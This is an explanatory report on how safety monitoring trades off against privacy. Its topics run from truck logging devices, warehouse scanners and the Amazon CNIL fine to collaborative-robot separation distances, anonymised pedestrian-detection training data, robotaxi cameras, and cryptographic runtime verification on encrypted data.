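US truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours between long rest periods. Many used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to cheat. In December 2017, the federal regulator began enforcing a rule that requires electronic logging devices, which record driving time automatically. Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* cites the government's prediction that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

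Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller treated the mandate as a natural experiment. Most large carriers already had the devices, so changes in their crash numbers indicate what would have happened without the rule. The rule mainly affected small carriers and owner-operators, who drive their own trucks. According to Overdrive's *Study*, an early version of the research used 4 million inspections of 224,878 carriers, with data from January 2017 to September 2018.

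The mandate achieved its immediate aim. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the most serious violations of the hours rules fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly.

Heavy Duty Trucking reports that after the electronic logging device mandate, crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Violations for unsafe driving increased at carriers of every size, but more at small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* quotes Balthrop, who called it surprising that accidents had not decreased among the carriers the mandate was meant for.

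The researchers attribute this to drivers hurrying. Truckers are often paid by the mile, so a strict limit on hours makes each hour more valuable. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving 12 hours at 60 mph and recording only 11. Covering the same distance in 11 hours requires averaging more than 65 mph. The electronic log exposes the extra hour but doesn't stop the driver from speeding up. The rule reduces crashes overall only if less fatigue prevents more crashes than faster driving causes.

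Other causes are possible. Demand for freight was strong in 2018, and small carriers that drove more miles would have had more crashes even if their drivers had been as careful as before. The increase in unsafe driving violations supports the researchers' explanation, but the early data cover less than nine months after enforcement began, and drivers and their customers may have needed longer to adjust their schedules.

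In an experiment in Kenya, minibus drivers with a device that monitored risky driving spent about 10% more hours on the road than other drivers, to make up for the income they lost by driving less dangerously (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). They brought in as much revenue as the other drivers. Drivers in this sector often already work 14 hours a day, so another 10% would add almost an hour and a half. Yet 98% of the drivers preferred to have the device, because their relationship with the bus owner had improved.

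In both countries, drivers protected their income by changing behavior that the device did not restrict. One response would be to add sensors, which would reveal more about the driver. Paying for waiting time, or by the hour, would reduce the pressure to hurry without collecting more data, though it would cost the employer more and could give drivers a reason to work slowly.

### Effects on performance and stress

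Two meta-analyses combine the results of many earlier studies of electronic monitoring across many kinds of work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table shows average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

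| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel, König and Lazar |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | not listed here | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as rule-breaking | not listed here | 0.09 |

On average, monitored people performed no better and were slightly more stressed. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11. If an employer monitors half of its workers and stress follows a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

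The two meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their results for stress and performance do not independently confirm each other. Ravid and colleagues also found more positive attitudes among workers whose employers monitored them openly and less invasively. But monitoring was linked to stress whatever form it took, so workers may find open, less invasive monitoring more acceptable but no less stressful.

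Neither meta-analysis measured injuries. Performance usually means the quantity or quality of work, and a driver who delivers the same number of parcels may have fewer or more near misses. An average effect of zero on performance is therefore compatible with both the benefits of coaching truck drivers and harm from monitoring that makes people hurry.

### Pace and injury in warehouses

In many warehouses, the handheld scanner that directs workers to the next item also records how quickly they work. Working faster is a hazard because it strains the body over ten hours of lifting and twisting.

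The majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee investigated the link between tracking and injuries in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (December 2024). They calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of tracking, since Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in size, use of robots and perhaps how thoroughly they record minor injuries.

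An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria provides more direct evidence. According to the committee's staff, it linked a lower risk of injury to a period during the pandemic when Amazon stopped disciplining workers for missing speed targets. Amazon did not make the change permanent. The company rejects the committee's conclusions and says a later internal review found that the study's analysis was wrong.

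If Soteria was right, the danger comes less from measuring the pace than from punishing workers who fall behind it. Managers could use the same scanner data to improve safety by finding tasks that require too many lifts an hour and slowing those tasks down. This would require totals for each task or area, not a score for each person.

### The Amazon fine in France

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023 for monitoring workers too intrusively. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that the CNIL objected to Amazon measuring how long scanners were inactive and how quickly workers scanned items. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another recorded interruptions of ten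 minutes or more. Amazon kept all of this data and the resulting statistics for every employee for 31 days, which the CNIL also considered excessive.

Amazon appealed and partly won. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine on 23 December 2025. The court held that certain tools for tracking productivity in real time were lawful under the EU's data protection rules. Enforcement Tracker's *Amazon France Logistique* now lists the fine as €15 million and records that the CNIL originally cited the rules on data minimisation, the legal basis for processing, information for the people concerned and security.

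So European law does not forbid employers from tracking work as it happens, but the €15 million penalty for the rest of the case is still substantial. For safety, it makes sense to judge current information and stored records separately. A manager who sees that a scanner has stopped can check whether the worker is hurt. A month of records of everyone's interruptions is more useful for ranking workers, and those records don't show whether someone was resting an aching back or chatting.

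The case concerned productivity and quality, so it does not settle how much data an employer may collect to prevent injuries. An employer that wanted to use scanner data for that purpose would still have to pass the necessity test.

### Fatigue is not an emotion

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless the system is intended "for medical or safety reasons". Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

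Under recital 18 of the act, physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. The recital mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, make the same distinction. A camera that measures eyelid closure to detect sleepiness therefore falls outside the ban. If its software also labels the driver as angry or anxious, the employer needs the safety exception.

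The Commission interprets that exception narrowly. In its view, safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. Its guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban does not cover software that guesses a worker's mood from the wording of emails.

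The distinction between fatigue and emotion protects useful alarms, but it does not stop an employer from using a lawful fatigue alarm as grounds for dismissal, which many drivers fear. The EU's closed-loop rule does not cover a separate camera that a fleet adds, so drivers rely mainly on general data protection law and employment law.

### Separating safety from discipline

The case for letting a supervisor see the video is based on the driving record of coached fleets. In the only controlled comparison described here, drivers improved more with coaching than with lights alone. This also benefits other road users, who have no say in how a fleet trains its drivers. Truck Driver News notes that supporters value the footage as evidence in accident investigations, where it may help drivers by showing that someone else was at fault.

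The main objection is that employers can use the same data for other purposes. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the logging mandate as the backbone for much wider corporate surveillance. The rule requires a device that records hours, but suppliers bundle it with other functions, and a company that has paid for the bundle has a reason to use all of them. A driver may accept a limit on hours that prevents exhausted driving and then find that the same equipment lets a dispatcher question every stop.

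Stricter limits on reuse would answer this objection better than a less revealing sensor, because managers can use even a bare log of hours to set a punishing pace. US airlines, for example, can join a voluntary programme that analyses routine flight data for safety, and the aviation regulator generally does not use that data to penalise pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A trucking company could similarly let a safety coach see the clips but keep them from managers who decide on pay and dismissal.

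If coaching is kept separate from discipline and the coach cannot tell anyone, a driver who keeps texting at the wheel after several sessions would stay on the road and endanger others. A workable rule would probably let the coach report deliberate or repeated dangerous behaviour under criteria that drivers know in advance. The separation might also weaken the coaching, if fear of punishment helped change drivers' behaviour in the NIOSH experiment. To find out, researchers would have to compare coaching with and without the possibility of discipline.

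## Robots and driverless cars that must detect people without identifying them

An industrial robot working beside people has to stop before it hits one of them. Its sensors need to show that someone is there and how far away they are, but not who they are, whereas a supervisor coaching a truck driver has to know who was driving. Engineers can calculate how much farther from people the robot would have to stay if it used a less revealing sensor. Driverless cars must also detect people without identifying them, but they travel among strangers and carry cameras that can record everyone they pass.

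### Stopping before a person can arrive

With *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones on the floor. The robot runs at full speed while both zones are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when they enter the inner one.

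The inner zone must extend at least as far as the *protective separation distance*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out a formula for this distance in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, it incorporated most of that specification into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the distance formulas moved into an annex that is binding on anyone who claims to meet the standard.

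A survey of sensors, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), explains the terms of the 2016 formula. With slightly different symbols, the distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ the time the system takes to react and *T*ₛ the time the robot takes to stop. The table explains the other terms and gives a worked example with illustrative values.

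| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks towards the robot while it reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 |
| The robot keeps moving before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
| Braking distance (*B*) | | 0.15 |
| How far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it (*C*) | | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty about the person's position (*Z*ₕ) | | 0.10 |
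| Uncertainty about the robot's position (*Z*ᵣ) | | 0.02 |
| Protective distance (*S*) | | 1.21 |

Unless the sensor measures how fast people move, the formula uses the deliberately pessimistic assumption that they walk straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s.

Suppose the factory installs a coarser sensor, which can locate a person only to within 0.4 metres instead of 0.1. The protective distance rises to 1.51 metres, which increases the area of a circular stopping zone by 56%. The worker is as well protected as before, but the factory loses floor space and the robot stops more often because more passers-by walk into the zone. The factory could instead keep the distance at 1.21 metres and slow the robot from 1.0 to about 0.64 m/s, assuming it brakes equally hard.

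A coarse sensor that responds quickly may need less space than a precise one that responds slowly, because the person and the robot keep moving while the system processes the data. If processing took another 0.2 seconds, for example because the system had to check encrypted readings, the required distance would grow by 0.52 metres. In this example, each extra tenth of a second adds as much distance as 26 centimetres of uncertainty about where the person is.

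Sensor delay matters even more for fast robots. In the survey, the distance for one robot arm moving at 5 m/s is only 0.236 metres before any allowance for the sensor. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can take a thirtieth of a second to capture a change, which alone would add 0.22 metres and nearly double the distance.

### When the guarantee fails

The formula gives a safety guarantee only if its assumptions hold. A person who runs at 3 m/s covers 0.56 metres more than the example allows for, and worn brakes make the robot slower to stop. The 0.4 metres allowed for position uncertainty must also be the maximum error. If it is only the average, the robot will sometimes stop too late.

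The guarantee fails if the sensor misses a person altogether. A short lapse works like a delay, so engineers can allow for it. In the example, if the camera takes 30 frames a second, each frame that misses the worker adds about nine centimetres to the margin. But no reasonable margin covers a worker who crouches behind a pallet for a minute and then stands up next to the robot.

A laser scanner can reduce this danger by stopping the robot for any unexpected object, without having to recognise people, but the robot then also stops for every stray trolley. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* explores distinguishing people from machines to make the work more efficient. This reduces the number of stops, but software that mistakes a worker for a trolley may let the robot carry on.

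### Comparing the sensors

Factories need evidence that a sensor will not fail unnoticed. The machinery standard ISO 13849 assigns a *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest), to the parts of a control system that protect people. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour, or on average less than one failure in about 114 years of continuous operation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of the robot standard generally required level d, while the 2025 edition sets minimum levels for specific safety functions.

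| Sensor | Certification for stopping a robot | What it can reveal about workers |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Widely available, usually at level d | Position and movement at one height, usually around the legs |
| Radar | Available for some models, including at level d | Position and movement, sometimes breathing, and possibly people behind a thin wall |
| Depth camera | Available for some models, not all at level d | Body shape, posture and gestures |
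| Colour camera | Not available for ordinary cameras, though a few specialised multi-camera systems have had it | Face, clothing and what the worker is doing |

The scanner that factories most often certify for this job is also among the least revealing sensors, so choosing it for safety also helps protect privacy. But if the factory stored the scanner's readings and compared them with the rota, a manager could work out how often someone left their post.

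A performance level describes how reliably the equipment works, so a certified scanner can still have blind spots. A scanner mounted at leg height, for example, cannot detect a person behind a pallet, and installers have to find such gaps.

### A camera that makes the robot more productive

Bajrami and colleagues added a camera to robot cells at two companies to find a better size for the inner zone, where a person's presence stops the robot. A laser scanner already kept the workers safe. With a smaller zone, the robot stops less often for people walking past, but it must move more slowly or brake harder. The best compromise depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is installed.

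The camera recorded colour and distance. Software reduced each person to a skeleton of up to 18 points, tracked them from frame to frame, and classified them as working at the cell or passing by. After several shifts, the system compared everyone's recorded movements with each possible zone and counted the stops that zone would have caused. In one cell, the proposed safety distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744, which would make a circular zone about 32% smaller. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

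The evidence comes from only two cells, and confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data. But the design separates safety from productivity unusually well. The camera has no connection to the robot's controls, and a safety engineer reviews each proposal. An error in the camera software can therefore lead to a poor recommendation, but the scanner still stops the robot.

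The factory therefore cannot justify the camera by the need to stop the robot. It would need another purpose, such as productivity or better data for the risk assessment, and the necessity test would apply to that purpose. Since the factory sets the zone only once, it could take the camera down after a few shifts and keep only a map of where people had stood. Bajrami and colleagues' wider plan, however, includes monitoring workers' posture and gaze.

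Worries about data protection made it harder to recruit companies, which were also reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests. The researchers found no test customers beyond the first two. They expect that processing pictures on the device without keeping them will become more important for acceptance.

### Cars cannot stop for everyone nearby

Driverless cars need more information about people than robot arms do. The robot standard does not cover places open to the public, and its worst-case approach would not work on a street. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. In a city there is nearly always someone on the pavement within that distance who could step into the road, so a car that stopped for all of them would hardly move.

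A driverless car has to distinguish a pedestrian from a post and predict whether the pedestrian is about to cross. This gives weaker protection than a fixed zone because its predictions are sometimes wrong.

A driverless car doesn't need to identify pedestrians to detect them, and it can delete its live pictures within moments. However, developers need a large collection of stored street scenes to train the detection software, and most of the people in those scenes never agreed to appear in them.

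### Training with blurred or replaced people

Developers could hide people's identities in the stored pictures. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) studied how this affects detection. In three public collections of pictures, they blurred people's faces or whole bodies, covered them in grey, or replaced them with realistic artificial ones. They then trained software on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones.

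The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when software finds more of the people, locates them more accurately and makes fewer false detections. Cityscapes and BDD100K contain street images taken from cars, while COCO contains everyday photographs.

| Training pictures | Cityscapes | BDD100K | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 55.7 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 (−0.1) | 31.7 (−0.3) | 50.3 (−5.4) |
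| Grey faces | 34.9 (−0.1) | 31.4 (−0.6) | 49.9 (−5.8) |
| Artificial faces | 35.0 (0.0) | 31.6 (−0.4) | 54.3 (−1.4) |
| Blurred bodies | 2.1 (−32.9) | 0.5 (−31.5) | 17.8 (−37.9) |
| Grey bodies | 0.7 (−34.3) | 0.0 (−32.0) | 17.4 (−38.3) |
| Artificial bodies | 20.3 (−14.7) | 12.8 (−19.2) | 24.0 (−31.7) |

Hiding faces made almost no difference on the street scenes, partly because few faces were visible. The face-finding software detected a face for 25% of the people in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K, compared with 64% in COCO. Blurring therefore left 93% of the people in BDD100K unchanged. The result is encouraging for typical pictures taken from a moving car, but provides little evidence about close-ups.

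Blurring whole bodies made the software almost useless for finding people in the street scenes. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that software trained on the altered COCO faces learned to associate the blur or grey patch with people. The same mistake could explain the poor results with whole bodies, because a detector that had learned to look for blurs would miss pedestrians who weren't blurred.

Artificial bodies worked much better, but still lowered the original score by 42% on Cityscapes and 60% on BDD100K. Some of the loss came from replacing people who were very small in the picture. When the researchers left bodies smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels unchanged, the BDD100K score rose from 12.8 to 19.9. Such small figures are probably hard to recognise, so leaving them unchanged may reduce privacy only a little.

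The effect of altering people's bodies in pictures also depends on what the software needs to find. When the researchers trained it to find only things other than people, altering bodies made bicycles harder to detect but did not affect the detection of cars, buses, trucks, trains or motorcycles. A company that wants to find damaged roads could probably remove every pedestrian from its pictures.

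Newer methods may close much of the gap. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced whole bodies using AI that generates pictures from text. Training on these pictures did not make person detection worse, while training on pictures from the replacement tool in the 2023 experiments did. The choice of detector can also matter. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier findings that older convolutional networks handled anonymised pictures better than vision transformers of similar size.

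Uber says it does not blur faces in the driving data it shares for training, because eye contact or a quick turn of the head helps software predict whether a pedestrian will cross. This is plausible, and the experiments above do not refute it, since they tested detection rather than prediction. To support the claim, Uber would need to compare predictions by software trained with and without blurred faces. If blurring does make predictions worse, realistic replacement faces that preserve the direction of the head and eyes might keep most of the benefit.

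None of these methods guarantees anonymity. Hukkelås and Lindseth point out that clothing, body shape and gait can identify someone whose face is hidden, and that the software may miss some of the faces it is supposed to hide.

### What robotaxis record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its Jaguar cars have up to 29 cameras that face outwards in every direction, and others that film the cabin. According to Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car*, the company may use the cabin cameras to help in emergencies, check that passengers follow the rules, see whether the car is clean, find lost property and improve its products. According to the same page, the microphones work only while a passenger is in contact with support staff.

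Waymo does not publish how long it keeps video, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). It keeps a customer's name, email address and trip history for as long as the account is active. Even if Waymo deleted the video immediately, the trip history could still show which clinics or places of worship a passenger had visited.

### Police requests

Deleting video can make a crime harder to solve, as in a San Francisco burglary that Carscoops describes. A thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole some clothing and left in the same car. By the time police served a warrant in April 2026, the company had deleted the cabin video. The faces in the exterior video were blurred, and the account details did not lead to a suspect.

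In some cases, the footage exists but the police don't receive it. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars around Phoenix go unsolved. Waymo generally wants a warrant or court order before it hands over video. In EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says the company also reviews how much each request covers.

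A clip showing the number plate of a fleeing car could help police, though the Phoenix records do not prove that video would have solved the cases. A company could save the relevant minutes as soon as police ask, so that routine deletion does not destroy them, and release them only if a court issues a warrant.

Waymo does not disclose how often police obtain its footage, Gizmodo reports, citing Wired. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) cites a Google report of nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, but that total covers all of Google's platforms. Neuman also describes a Los Angeles case in which Waymo video helped police investigate a hit-and-run.

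Sometimes Waymo contacts the police itself. In July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from one of its cars. The police said that Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and that the company then disabled the car and called them. Officers had received a report of a firearm, so they carried out a high-risk traffic stop. They later released the teenagers to their parents.

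If the guns had been real, the alert could have saved lives. But a false alarm that brings armed officers is much more dangerous than an unnecessary chime from a driver monitor. More detail might have protected the teenagers, because officers who knew the guns were toys could have approached the car more calmly.

### Tesla employees and customers' videos

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared videos and pictures from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings remained anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording had been made.

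Some Tesla employees had access to such recordings because they labelled pedestrians, signs and other objects to train the company's driving software. The case shows how a legitimate safety purpose can create an opportunity for misuse, although Reuters relied on former employees, did not obtain the recordings and could not establish how common the sharing was.

Blurring faces would not have hidden the man's body or where he was recorded. Tesla could have reduced the risk more by removing locations before anyone saw the pictures, giving employees only the clips they had to label, and logging who opened or copied them. None of these measures would have made the pictures less useful for training a pedestrian detector.

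### Which footage makes people safer

The exterior cameras protect people most directly while the car is driving, and they can do this without identifying anyone or storing footage. Developers do need stored footage for training, but the experiments suggest that they can blur faces in typical street scenes without making detection much worse. After a crash, investigators need clear video from outside the car, but usually only from the minutes around the collision.

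The safety case for cabin cameras is weaker. They can show that a passenger has collapsed or that a child is alone in the car, which a driverless taxi has no driver to notice. Checking for rubbish or a forgotten phone protects property and convenience, and one picture taken after the passenger leaves would be enough. In Neuman's article, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. The comparison supports watching passengers during the ride more than recording them, because a driver does not keep a video of every passenger.

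Helping police solve other people's crimes may also make the public safer, but the car does not need this footage to drive safely. If a company kept all its video in case the police wanted it, the fleet would become a general surveillance system. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, warns in the same article against using legal duties as a pretext for indiscriminately collecting identifiable data.

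Unlike passengers, who can choose another taxi, people on the street cannot avoid the exterior cameras. In the UK, they can ask Waymo for footage of themselves, but they must give a precise time and place, which someone who never noticed the car would not know. Waymo then provides about 30 seconds of blurred video.

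## Checking safety rules on encrypted data

A company that keeps its recordings private protects the people in them from outsiders, but outsiders then have to trust that it follows its safety rules. An inspector could demand the data, but that would let one more organisation see recordings of workers, patients or passengers. With cryptography, the company and the inspector can jointly calculate whether the company has broken a rule, without the inspector seeing the data.

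These methods are a form of *runtime monitoring*, which checks a system's behaviour against an exact rule, the *specification*, while the system runs. If everyone follows the procedure, the inspector gets the same alarms as from the raw data, so this kind of privacy does not lower the detection rate. It does take time, from less than a tenth of a second to about 20 seconds per check in recent experiments.

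### One bit per round

*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes the problem as one between two parties. One runs the monitored system, such as a hospital or an office building, and holds its data. The other is an outside monitor, such as an inspector. The two parties check the safety rule in rounds, which might be a second apart for a metro and a day apart for a bank.

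The specification is a *state machine*, a rule with a memory. Write σ[*r*] for the data in round *r* and μ[*r*] for the memory at the start of that round. Two functions then define the rule:

- μ[*r* + 1] = nextstate(σ[*r*], μ[*r*])
- result of round *r* = flag(σ[*r*], μ[*r*])

The flag is a single bit, 1 if the system has violated the rule and 0 if it has not. The inspector should learn only the flag, not the memory, which summarises earlier data.

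In one example, a building has two types of employee, and type B must never outnumber type A. Type B might be trainees who each need a supervisor. The memory consists of two counts.

| Round | At the doors | Type A inside | Type B inside | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two A and one B enter | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | One B enters | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | One A leaves | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The inspector sees 0, 0, 1 and never the counts.

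The building's operator could run this check alone and report the result, but then the inspector would have to trust the report. Henzinger and colleagues also want to hide the rule from the operator in some cases, because organisations adapt to a measure they know about. They cite the English hospital trust Mid Staffordshire, where financial targets led staff to neglect patients.

A hidden rule is harder to game, but it weakens the privacy guarantee because the operator cannot tell what the bit reveals. If the data included badge numbers, an inspector could secretly replace the rule with "Is this particular employee in the building?" At one round a minute, the inspector could check 1,440 times a day. Someone both sides trust, such as a judge, would probably have to approve the rule first.

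### Locking a truth table

Henzinger and colleagues use *garbled circuits*, a technique the computer scientist Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. The simplest garbled circuit is a single AND gate. Suppose a robot must never move while a person is in its stopping zone. The factory knows whether the robot is moving and whether someone is in the zone, and the inspector should learn only whether both are true.

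The factory's computer picks six random strings: L0 and L1 for the two possible values of the first input, R0 and R1 for the second, and S0 and S1 for the output. It then encrypts the correct output string for each row of the gate's truth table, using that row's two input strings as keys.

| Robot moving | Person in zone | Violation | What the factory sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | S0, locked with L0 and R0 |
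| 0 | 1 | 0 | S0, locked with L0 and R1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | S0, locked with L1 and R0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | S1, locked with L1 and R1 |

The factory sends only the last column, with the rows in random order, and tells the inspector that S0 means 0 and S1 means 1. If the robot is moving and the zone is empty, the factory also sends L1 and R0. These look like random strings to the inspector, but they decrypt exactly one row, which contains S0. The inspector now knows that there was no violation, but not whether the robot was standing still, the zone was empty, or both.

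Sometimes the inspector holds one of the two inputs, such as a secret starting value for the memory. The parties then use *oblivious transfer*, which gives the inspector only the string that matches this input, without the factory learning which string that was.

A real rule needs hundreds or thousands of gates. The factory tells the inspector what the strings mean only for the final flag. Every other string the inspector unlocks serves as a key to the next gate. Henzinger and colleagues adapted this to rules with a memory by reusing the strings that represent the memory at the end of one round as keys in the next. The inspector's computer therefore carries the two employee counts from round to round but cannot read them. After the set-up, each round takes a single message from the operator to the inspector.

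### Hiding the rule as well

To keep the rule secret, the inspector also has to hide how the gates connect. Every gate is a NAND gate, which outputs the opposite of AND. NAND gates alone can form any circuit, so the type of gate reveals nothing about the rule.

For a wire that leaves one gate, the inspector picks a random element *g* of a mathematical group. For the point where this wire enters the next gate, the inspector picks a secret exponent *t* and calculates *g*ᵗ. The operator receives all these elements but cannot tell which *g* belongs to which *g*ᵗ. The operator then makes the keys by raising every element to a secret power α, using one power for 0 and another for 1. When the inspector opens the first gate and finds *g*^α, raising it to the power *t* gives

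(*g*^α)ᵗ = (*g*ᵗ)^α,

which is the key to the next gate. The inspector can follow the connections, and the operator cannot see them.

These powers take a long time to calculate because the numbers are at least 1,024 bits long. On a single personal computer, with 1,024-bit numbers, the employee rule took 18.94 seconds per round and needed 7,127 gates. A rule that no program may lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row took 19.96 seconds and needed 5,700 gates. Two rules about blood sugar, with roughly 100 gates each, took less than a quarter of a second. Each gate therefore took about two to four milliseconds.

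The time each round takes depends mainly on how complicated the rule is. When Henzinger and colleagues added data from internal doors that the rule ignored, each round took only slightly longer. So an inspector can check a short rule about a very large system fairly quickly. Rounds are also faster if the operator is allowed to know the rule, because the parties can then use ordinary random strings.

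A practical version would probably be slower than these tests. The US standards institute NIST has long required at least 2,048 bits for this kind of cryptography in government systems, and the time per round rises faster than the number of bits.

### Learning how close a system came

*Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) also uses garbled circuits, for cases such as a traffic authority that checks drones without seeing their routes. Both sides learn the *robustness*, a number that measures how far the recorded behaviour was from breaking the rule, instead of one bit. If the rule is that a drone must always fly at least 50 metres high, the robustness is the lowest recorded height minus 50. For heights of 80, 62, 53 and 70 metres, it is 3.

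The authority can use a shrinking margin to anticipate a violation, but the margin reveals more than a flag would. The authority knows the threshold, so it can work out that the drone's lowest height was 53 metres. The drone's operator knows the heights and could guess that the threshold is 50. Encryption cannot prevent either inference, because both follow from the result itself.

Checking a simple rule on a ten-sample recording took about one second. The time grew exponentially with the recording's length, partly because the circuit has to accept any rule up to a certain complexity. Koll and colleagues consider their software impractical for live monitoring beyond about 50 samples, although dedicated hardware could extend the range. The parties also have to fix the recording's length in advance. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a newer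 method that starts only once the full recording exists, so it suits product tests and audits but cannot raise an alarm in time.

### Computing on encrypted readings

Sometimes the outside party should not learn the result either. A woman with diabetes may want a company to check her blood sugar against its secret rules without learning her readings or whether they set off an alarm. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this. It uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The woman's device encrypts each reading, and the company's server applies the rules and sends back an encrypted result that only her device can decrypt.

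The server turns the rule into a diagram of states, such as "normal", "low for one reading" and "low for two readings". Each encrypted bit of a reading has to select the next state. The basic operation is a switch. Given an encrypted bit *d* and two encrypted values *a* and *b*, the server produces an encrypted version of

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*,

which equals *a* if *d* is 1 and *b* if *d* is 0. The server goes through the same steps in both cases, so the company cannot tell which value it selected.

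The encryption is secure partly because it adds a little random noise to every value. Each operation adds more, and too much noise makes the decrypted answer wrong. The server therefore has to reduce the noise regularly by *bootstrapping*, which takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as a switch.

Banno and colleagues tested two algorithms on readings from simulated patients, taken once a minute. The first took 0.05 to 0.21 seconds per reading on all six rules. The second took 2 to 5 milliseconds on three simple rules and 22 to 24 seconds on two complicated ones, but ran out of memory on the sixth. Even 24 seconds is less than the minute between readings, so the server could keep up. The patient's device also has to encrypt each reading, which took 1.47 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and 0.04 seconds on a similar one with special encryption hardware.

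The 2022 system could compare a reading with a fixed threshold, but it could not efficiently add or multiply readings. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) solved this by combining two encryption schemes, one quick at arithmetic and one quick at logic. With the faster algorithm for each rule, the system took 0.25 to 0.52 seconds per blood sugar reading. A common glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes, so this delay hardly matters.

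Delay matters more on the road. Waga and colleagues also tested a rule about the safe distance to the car in front, which depends on the speeds of both cars. The faster algorithm took 0.51 seconds to process a reading. They think this is likely fast enough to warn drivers because it is close to a human reaction time. But drivers can only react after the warning, so the delay adds to their reaction time. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in 0.51 seconds.

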